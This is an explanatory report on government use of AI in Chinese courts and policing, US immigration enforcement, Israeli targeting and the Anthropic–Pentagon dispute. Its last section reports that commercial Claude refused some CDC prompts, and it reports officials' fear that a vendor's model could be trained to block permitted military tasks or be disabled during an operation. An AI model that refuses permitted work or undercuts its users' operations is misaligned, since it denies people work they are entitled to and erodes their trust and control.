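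After buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI can replace officers who might refuse an order, although somebody still has to act on what the software finds. Within two years of a first contract signed after unrest, a software company had released about ten more products than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

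Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a city owns isn't close to random. A police force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also start paying more informants, and the informants could be what prevents the next riot. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' prospects of promotion. None explained the result, but others remain possible. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is significant only at the 10% level.

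The data also have gaps. Censorship could make a city look calmer than it is, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security agencies' AI contracts in the heavily policed region of Xinjiang. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

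### How a court warns its own judges

Chinese courts are not independent of the Party, but judges have traditionally had some room to interpret the law in ordinary cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and documents, reports that reforms under President Xi Jinping have tightened constraints on this discretion.

Before ruling, a judge has to search for similar cases, which software selects from past judgments. If her draft ruling departs from what other judges have done, the software may send an alert. The Diplomat (2019) described an early version, used mainly for criminal sentences, that automatically notified the judge's superiors so that they could supervise her more closely. Luo reports that judges have to justify a departure to the court's leadership before they can proceed, and that some platforms also propose a correction. One provincial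 high court described the change as moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

Whether a sentence looks abnormal depends on which cases the software treats as similar. Suppose a teenager steals a phone to pay for his mother's medicine, and the judge wants to give him a suspended sentence. If the software matches cases by the value of the goods, it may compare him with professional thieves, and the sentence will look abnormal. If it also considers motive, the same sentence may look ordinary. According to Luo, court authorities often decide internally what counts as a similar case. Some of the judge's discretion has therefore moved to them, much as the Dutch grant officers' discretion moved to the designers of their software.

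The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets the official limits on AI in the courts. Under Article 5, AI may never make a judicial decision in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are for reference only, users may stop using it, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. But under Article 10, courts should support AI that warns of departures from the usual standards of judgment and helps to prevent corruption.

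A Chinese judge can therefore still reject the software's suggestion, a power that Australian aged-care assessors lost. But she has to explain herself to her superiors only if she rejects it. Her right to stop using AI also has little effect if the search is mandatory and the alerts go to someone else.

Asking a judge for reasons is not unreasonable in itself, and written reasons and audits would have been a sensible compromise in Australian aged care. However, it matters who reads the reasons and when. The parties and an appeal court can examine a judge's explanation of a lenient sentence if she gives it in her judgment, but if she has to explain the sentence to the head of her court beforehand, he has a chance to change the outcome. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn that the growing interest in governing by algorithm could be tied to attacks on judges' authority,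 and not only in China.

The 2022 rules also require AI in the courts to be fair and transparent. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with American, British and Australian ones and argue that such shared terms are interpreted very differently. Article 6 of the rules seems to be an example, since it requires systems to be open to examination by "relevant authoritative entities" but doesn't mention defendants or their lawyers.

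### What the software changes in practice

Xu's *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System* analysed more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that mandatory searches had significantly broadened the influence of past cases.

More detailed evidence comes from Shanghai, where prosecutors and judges use a system called "206". It considers more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, and recommends a sentence based on past verdicts. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) used data from the city's prosecution service and found that cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

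The time saving is substantial if the two groups of cases were equally difficult. The acceptance rates may show that the recommendations had become more reasonable, or only that prosecutors and judges who consult the same system tend to agree even when it is wrong. Wu and Lin also found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who had seen the system's number struggled to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. The system also made it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else for a mistake.

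The defendant is in a weaker position. Defence lawyers can't use the system or challenge its algorithms, and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it. This matters most in plea negotiations. 87% of criminal cases now go through a procedure that offers leniency for a guilty plea. A prosecutor may show the defendant a predicted sentence of three to five years to persuade him to accept three. An experienced defence lawyer might think two years more likely, but can't find out why the system predicted a longer sentence.

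Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial view before they consult AI. Judges in Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, apparently work in roughly this order. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) examines a court there that uses a language model to draft judicial opinions. The judge first decides the case, then the model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them.

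This prevents the model from choosing the outcome. But a judge who doesn't write her own reasons may never notice that they are weak, and the same risk arises with the preambles of American regulations.

Luo found that judges elsewhere worked in the opposite order, starting from the outcome the software recommended and then looking for precedents to justify it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views. Both accounts may be accurate, since courts use different systems. Article 5 would permit either method as long as the judge formally makes the decision.

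### Faster and more consistent courts

Rising caseloads give Chinese courts a reason to want help from AI. They accepted about 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report (2026). China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported that AI cut the time needed to prepare a document in Shenzhen from an hour to under five minutes. The city's intermediate court says each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. That was 249 more than in the previous year and 261 more than the provincial average.

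The court reported these figures itself, and they don't measure the quality of the judgments. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the time available per case fell from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. Saving 55 minutes on one document would account for most of that difference. The other 25 minutes might come from automating more of the clerical work, or from spending less time reading and thinking.

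Some national claims are difficult to interpret. According to The Decoder, officials at the top court's information centre said that smart courts had saved 1.7 billion hours of work between 2019 and 2021. That equals the full-time work of about 280,000 people for three years, so it presumably includes time saved by litigants and their lawyers.

Litigants seem to benefit. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarises research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, who surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They found that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving people cheaper ways to settle disputes. But litigants told Luo that filing systems based on keywords might reject complex or unusual claims. Someone with a new kind of complaint may therefore never reach a judge.

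Consistency also has value. Two people who steal the same model of phone in similar circumstances should not get very different sentences because one of them knows the judge, and an alert could expose a judge who has taken a bribe. But the software cannot determine from the sentence alone whether the judge was corrupt or had noticed something important about the case.

### The limits on language models

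Shenzhen's system now covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents, and courts in dozens of other cities are due to adopt it. In March 2026, the top court's president, Zhang Jun, told China's parliament that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). This restates the principle from 2022. According to a University of Oxford survey of national practices, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, and training in the use of AI is neither mandatory nor systematic.

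AI agents make the principle harder to apply because they choose their own steps. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a Chinese guide to agents in the courts, supports using them for repetitive work such as serving documents and entering data, but warns that judges' core powers could become "hollowed out". The warning carries some weight because the Shenzhen court helped to produce the guide, together with two universities and a research institute. But the guide is only guidance, and a judge with 744 cases a year has a strong incentive to let an agent do more.

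The Party's anti-corruption bodies are using language models too. In *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, Kam (2025) names DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as one of the main tools. She thinks it makes the campaign more efficient but raises ethical concerns. The bodies had already tried a different kind of AI on local officials, some of whom got rid of it.

### Local governments that switched the system off

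In early 2019 the journalist Stephen Chen described a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust" (*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*). The Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the Party's internal control bodies. It could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as an unusual increase in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. If the estimated probability of corruption was high enough, the system alerted the authorities. An official in Hunan province who still used it said that people checked every result and always made the final decision.

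The researchers tried to avoid a backlash by testing the system in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and far from the centres of power. Officials were still reluctant to give up their data, and some argued that no law allowed a machine to read it. At least three local governments in Hunan switched the system off. One researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology".

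Chen's report relies mainly on unnamed researchers, who may have preferred to blame nervous officials rather than flaws in their own system. One admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. The local governments did not respond to requests for comment, so cost, false alarms and the missing legal basis cannot be ruled out as reasons.

The claim that the system was too efficient is also doubtful. It had caught 8,721 people since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, the Party's campaign disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people. The 30 test areas made up about 1% of the country's administrative area, but the people caught there were about 0.6% of the national total. This comparison is crude because poor and remote areas may have fewer officials, but it does not suggest that the system found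 an unusual amount of corruption.

Still, the case shows a practical obstacle to controlling officials with AI. The system needed data from the governments it monitored, and those governments could turn it off. An individual judge can't turn off the alerts about her. The case is also an awkward example of people keeping control over a machine, because the officials in Hunan may have been protecting themselves from scrutiny, whereas courts and inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands helped people whom the state had harmed.

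Despite their resistance, China has since issued guidelines on using AI to detect corruption in public bidding, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken bribes to pass on to reviewers. One anti-corruption official explained that there were too many tenders for people to examine each one.

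### What rulers learn from their own data

Greater control over people and officials may not make an autocrat stronger in the long run. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) starts from the problem that every government has to find out whether its policies work. Elected politicians learn from votes, opposition parties and a critical press. Autocrats suppress much of this criticism and depend on reports from subordinates, who have reasons to hide bad news.

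A ruler can use machine learning to estimate what people think without letting them say it in public, but the estimates depend on which data the state collects and what it tells the system to look for. If the police mostly arrest members of a group they already distrust, a model trained on arrest records will flag more people from that group. The police will then arrest more of them, and the new records will seem to confirm the original suspicion. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the people affected have a better chance of exposing it.

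Alerts for judges could have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of 100 judges think the usual three-year sentence for some offence is too harsh and give two years instead. After the court introduces alerts, 20 of the 30 start giving three years to avoid explaining themselves. Agreement in the database rises from 70% to 90%. This looks like progress to a senior official, but no judge has changed her mind, and the official has lost a sign that the usual sentence may be wrong.

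Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local governments would prefer to hide. If facial recognition deters people from protesting against a polluting factory, Beijing may not hear about the factory. The fall in unrest that the economists measured could therefore be a success for the police that also leaves the leadership less informed.

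Zero Trust is a partial counterexample, because its designers wanted to catch officials who falsified data. The system could compare records from different sources and use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government paid for. AI may well help a ruler with verifiable questions like this one. It is less likely to help a ruler learn whether the village wanted the road or needed a clinic more, especially if villagers are afraid to complain.

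The evidence for Farrell and colleagues' argument is also weaker than the evidence that police AI reduces unrest. Two of their main examples are officials in Wuhan who concealed early Covid cases and officials who moved poor villagers into city apartments to meet poverty targets. In both cases officials deceived their superiors, as people did long before machine learning, and neither case shows that AI made the deception worse. Xi later acknowledged that the poverty campaign's uniform numerical targets might have been a mistake, so some bad news does reach him.

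The two arguments are compatible, because facial recognition could help a government stay in power while leaving it worse informed. The unrest data show how much the AI that police had already acquired reduced unrest in a given quarter, but the harm that Farrell and colleagues expect could take years to appear. If they are right, a government that makes more mistakes would stay in power longer, and citizens would have fewer ways to point out those mistakes.

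## AI in United States immigration enforcement

Chinese police forces bought more facial-recognition software after local unrest. In the United States, immigration officials responded to campus protests over the war in Gaza by searching for foreign students and academics who had taken part, to cancel their visas or deport them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also uses software from the data-analysis company Palantir to decide where to look for people to arrest and deport. Lawsuits by professors, students and unions revealed a lot about the campaign against protesters, because officials had to testify. There is strong evidence that officials wanted control, but much less that AI chose the people who lost their visas.

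### From a website to an arrest

Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident married to an American citizen, took part in protests at Columbia University. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that accuses people of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, had published a profile of him. In early March 2025, officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, told Peter Hatch, the head of an ICE intelligence office, to review the student protesters on that website. The federal judge William Young (2025), in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, describes what happened next:

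1. Hatch's office formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts to go through about 5,000 names. For people of interest, they compiled a report from official records, news articles and social media posts. Khalil's report, dated 6 March, listed no criminal history.
2. The next day Andre Watson, who ran ICE's national security division, signed a letter asking the State Department to consider whether Khalil was deportable.
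3. John Armstrong, the senior consular official, reviewed such cases. He could revoke a student's visa himself, but for a permanent resident like Khalil he made a recommendation to the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio.
4. Rubio had to determine personally that Khalil's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest, because the law otherwise protects noncitizens from deportation for lawful speech.
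5. The State Department told DHS the result, and agents arrested Khalil that month.

A person usually learns of the process at the last step and can only then contest it.

The case passed through several officials, but most of them left the judgment to someone else. Hatch testified that his analysts looked for "indicators" and did not judge whether someone supported terrorism. Nobody had given him a definition of such support. Watson's letter left the question to Rubio, and Armstrong had never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes passages in which Young called the review "essentially frictionless" and found that officials approved almost every name the analysts sent them.

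The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the 5,000 people on the list. Normally they would have written one on everyone they reviewed, but because the list was so long, Hatch understood that they should cover only people involved in protests.

### How much of this did AI do?

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and revoke their visas. The initiative, "Catch and Revoke", would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Three labour unions suing the State Department and DHS repeat this claim in the UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), citing Axios. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department Plans to Use AI to Revoke Visas of Students* also describes the plan as "reported".

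In the diplomatic cable that launched Catch and Revoke, which is public, Rubio told consular officers to monitor visa holders vigilantly and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. Revocations at least doubled within months, but more vigilant officers could have produced that increase without AI. Young's account of the Tiger Team describes human analysts, and at least 75% of their leads came from Canary Mission.

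AI would matter more if the government wanted to watch every foreign student instead of only those on a list that somebody else had compiled. Hatch testified that a small group of analysts might have needed six months for 5,000 names, which was too slow for his superiors. At that pace, reviewing the roughly 1.5 million foreign students in the country would take 150 years. The unions allege, citing NBC News, that DHS is already searching the social media histories of all of them. They also quote an ICE purchasing document in which officials wrote that tools from the surveillance company Penlink extract intelligence that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone".

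The government responded that the unions had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to continue on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. He has not ruled on whether the surveillance is unlawful. If the case reaches the evidence stage, the government may have to reveal what the software does.

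The unions also argue that AI struggles with context and so flags more speech than people would, according to FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs*. For example, a program might flag a student who posted a Hamas leaflet to condemn it. This is plausible, but the unions allege it without having measured it. The human process also worked badly, since officials acted on terms that nobody had defined. With a language model, someone would at least have to write the criterion down, as DOGE's staff did for the humanities grants, and a court could then read it.

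### The government's case

The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. According to FOX 9's *Trump administration says it has revoked 6,000+ student visas*, a senior official told Fox News that all of these students had broken the law or expressed support for terrorism. The official said about 4,000 had broken the law, with offences including assault and drunk driving. The law lets the department revoke a visa at any time, and no consular service has enough staff to keep checking everyone it has admitted.

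At the trial before Young, Armstrong made the security argument, saying that if officials got such decisions wrong, "you get 9/11". Young acknowledged the pressure on officials even though he ruled against the policy. They would understandably rather revoke too many visas than too few, because they may have to live with many deaths if they miss an attacker but will probably never meet a student whose visa they wrongly cancel.

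But this argument fits the best-known cases poorly. Rubio and other officials acknowledged that none of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for terrorists. One of the students, Rümeysa Öztürk, had co-written an opinion essay in the Tufts University student newspaper. The Tiger Team also moved analysts to the search for protesters from ICE's counterterrorism and counterintelligence units, whose usual work was closer to what Armstrong described.

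Mistakes were also common in the enforcement of ordinary immigration rules. In spring 2025, ICE terminated about 4,700 records in the database of foreign students under a "Student Criminal Alien Initiative". Many of these students had no criminal record that would justify termination, and the only explanation they received was "otherwise failing to maintain status", according to Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* (2025). ICE restored the records but left a note of each termination in them. In May, federal judge Jeffrey White temporarily barred the government from arresting the students or penalising them because of the terminations.

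FOX 9 reviewed court cases in Minnesota and found that nearly a dozen students had won relief and the government had lost every time. Students with strong cases are more likely to sue, so these results don't show how many of the 6,000 revocations were wrong. A student can also spend weeks in detention before a wrong decision is corrected. Dogukan Gunaydin, a graduate student with an old drunk-driving offence, won in immigration court because the offence was not grounds for deportation. The government appealed and kept him locked up until another judge ordered his release, after a total of 56 days in detention.

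### A map of people to arrest

ICE's use of targeting software is better documented. Its app ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, shows potential deportation targets as pins on a map. An officer who selects a pin sees the person's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number, and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to be at the pinned address. The officer can also draw a line around a neighbourhood and select everyone inside it.

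These details come from a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, as reported in The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. The app's name also appears in a $29.9 million agreement between ICE and Palantir. ICE has separately hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that would use AI to identify and track targets.

DHS describes ELITE's output as "normalized address data" and says it is not meant to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) explains that this position keeps the app out of the "high-impact" category, which would bring stricter oversight. However, in sworn testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said that agents used the app to find areas with many targets. He said they would choose a denser area over a single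 house with a 10% chance that the target lived there.

Both accounts can be true. The app can influence which streets officers visit, and so which people they question, even though it doesn't decide whether someone is deportable and an officer makes each arrest.

Officers can have good reason to visit an area even when each address in it is doubtful. Suppose a few streets contain 20 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. Officers can expect to find two of their targets there and, if the chances are independent, have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if 400 adults live on those streets, the chance that any particular adult is one of those targets is only 0.5%. The scores therefore give officers almost no reason to suspect anyone they meet there. As with the Dutch fraud flags, someone has to check each person separately.

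Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* similarly argues that a likelihood score doesn't give officers the specific facts about a person and place that they need to get a judge's warrant to enter a home. The article suggests this may be why ELITE appears designed for area operations. A simpler explanation is that officers can make more arrests per trip where there are more targets.

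Accurate address scores could also protect people. If officers avoid houses with low scores, they will frighten fewer families who have no connection to the person they want. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on ELITE's accuracy or on how people review its results, so nobody outside the government can work out how often it leads officers to the wrong home.

Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. People generally give a health department their address to get care or other help. If a man has his medical mail sent to his sister's house, this is harmless to her unless the address appears on ICE's map. Officials could argue that the government already holds the information and that nobody has a right to hide from a lawful deportation order. Sharing addresses could still make the data worse for both agencies, because some people may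 give a false address or avoid the doctor if they expect the health department to pass their address on.

Federal law also requires the government to publish a privacy assessment for the app. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published one, and that new employees could use the app before they had passed their background checks.

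Officers' training matters because they are the main safeguard against a bad result. While ICE was hiring 10,000 more officers, it used an AI tool to identify applicants with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight. According to The New Republic's summary of an NBC report, the tool classified most of the recent applicants as experienced, including people who had never worked in law enforcement. ICE noticed the mistake only in mid-autumn 2025, when most of the hiring was over. It was correcting the mistake, but some officers may already have started work with half the training they needed.

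### How a record in Maine led to a border stop

In January 2026, Carlyn Williams observed immigration arrests in Maine. An ICE agent entered her name and vehicle into Investigative Case Management, another Palantir system. In March, border officers subjected her and her spouse to extra screening when they returned from Canada. The government has admitted in court that the agent's entry led to the stop, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

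The agent created records on eight observers. The government says he believed they might threaten officers and wanted his colleagues to have the information if they met the observers again. That precaution would be sensible against someone who had made a threat. The observers have sued, and allege that agents also photographed them and ran facial-recognition searches.

An agent, not the software, decided that Williams was dangerous. The software then relayed the agent's opinion to border officers who had not seen what happened in Maine. It also made observing the agency's work riskier, although observers are one of the few checks on how officers treat people during an arrest.

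In June 2026 ICE gave Palantir an order worth about $45.8 million to combine ICE's case files with tools for analysing them, and to connect the new system to those of the border agency, the FBI and others. ICE will own the records and any "derived analytical data", such as a link the software infers between two people. Biometric Update found no explanation in the public privacy documents of what happens to such a link if someone later corrects or deletes the record behind it. The Dutch agency that could not delete its withdrawn decisions had a simpler version of this problem.

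### What the courts have changed

Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the officials had set out to chill the free speech of noncitizens, who have the same right to it as citizens. In January 2026 he set the policy aside. He also ordered that judges must presume retaliation if a noncitizen member of the academic associations that had sued loses their immigration status and challenges the loss in court. The government can rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, according to *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration's Ability to Deport Noncitizens*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the associations. The order puts the burden of proof on the state, whereas Robodebt made benefit recipients disprove their debts. But the protection covers only those associations' members, as AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2* points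 out.

In the Stanford Daily case, Judge Noël Wise held on 28 August 2026 that the law's provisions on deportation and visa revocation are unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech. Just after the ruling, the two departments had not said whether they would appeal, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*. Higher courts could still overturn the ruling.

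Neither ruling restricts the software. The government may still search public posts for evidence of a crime, and ICE may still use ELITE. The judges limited what officials may do with what they find. This approach may be more durable because it applies equally to an analyst, a website and a language model. But it is harder to enforce when the government can cite a different reason for revoking a visa, and Armstrong testified that the revocation power covers "any reason".

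The rulings also came after some people had stopped speaking out. One of the plaintiffs, a foreign student whom the court calls Jane Doe, has a profile on Canary Mission. To her knowledge, the government has never taken action against her, but she stopped going to protests and took down her main social media account. By the time of the trial, she expressed her views in public only by wearing watermelon earrings, a symbol of support for Palestinians that she could quickly take off.

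## AI in military targeting and the dispute over limits on military use

Armed forces identify people to attack using methods similar to those in ICE's app, which shows officers where they might find someone to arrest. In war, a wrong result can kill someone before anybody reviews it. Competition between states should also push hardest towards AI in war, since the side that decides more slowly may lose. Two cases test this expectation: the Israeli military's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, and a 2026 dispute between the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude.

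### How an army chooses a target

An intelligence analyst often starts with a small piece of information, such as a phone number or an informant's tip. She compares it with intercepted calls, drone footage and other sources to establish who a possible target is, what he does for the enemy and where he will be. A commander, usually with a legal adviser, then considers whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This work is slow, and each person involved has a chance to notice that the target is the wrong person.

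Software can search the records of a whole population for people who resemble known fighters, so it produces far more candidates. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system had produced 100 a day. Unless the army adds reviewers, each candidate gets less attention. A team with 40 hours of staff time a day could spend ten hours on each of four candidates, but would have only 24 minutes for each of 100.

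### The allegations about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They also said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Before the war, they said, the army had reserved this kind of individual targeting for senior commanders.

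One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. The software sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, or people who had the same name as a militant or used his old phone. Confirming that a target was male would not rule out a policeman whose calling pattern resembled a militant's.

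Reviewing all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. At a 10% error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so neither figure describes what happened to those people. The 3,700 also excludes the families and neighbours of men the system identified correctly. The officers said the army often struck people at home and, early in the war, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

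Reviewing each person for ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly 39 eight-hour days for 20 officers. That is a long time in a war, but a large army could easily have managed it. If the officers' account is right, the review was short because commanders wanted to attack many people quickly, and the software made that possible.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

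Later reporting has supported parts of the allegations. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas during the 2021 fighting. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial, though the officer also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the military had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% still come only from the anonymous officers, and no independent investigator appears to have checked them against military records.

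### What each side wanted from Claude

The American dispute is much better documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records. Most of the details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Much of her technical account relies on statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut.

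American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Defense Department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not shut the model down once it was in use. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

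That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its argument about weapons was mainly technical. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, it said that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that it had offered to help the department make them more reliable. To justify the surveillance prohibition, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

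The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The disagreement was therefore largely about who decides how the limits apply, because including a phrase such as "mass surveillance" in a contract gives the supplier a say in what it means. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had once proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander facing an attack could reasonably object to waiting for a software company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Anthropic later said that operational decisions belonged to the military.

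### The deadline and the ban

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

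Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that months of talks had stalled over the two exceptions.

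The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, in which he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained about the company's hostility in the press. But on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

The military also found Claude hard to give up. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes The Washington Post as reporting that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran in March. Public accounts don't show which targeting decisions Claude influenced, if any. Fox News reported that the military said people made the final decisions in that conflict, but how long they spent on review also matters, as the Lavender allegations show.

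### Two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Officials reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block permitted tasks |
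| Effect | Strikes down the first designation and the wider ban | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Lin had already suspended the measures in March. In her preliminary order, Lin (2026) noted that the department was still free to switch suppliers. In August, she concluded that it had gone much further and retaliated against protected speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. According to MeriTalk, her ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

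In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the company's actions, not its motives, mattered under the law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

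The two courts emphasised different stages of a model's development and use. Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude already running on the military's systems, so Michael's fear of interference in the middle of an operation has little support. But Anthropic trains each new version and could train one to refuse certain work. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

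The government had also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. She pointed out that accepting the department's terms would not have removed that risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the government really feared hidden refusals, it would therefore have reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, as the department and its cloud providers already do with each new version of Claude before approving it.

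Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

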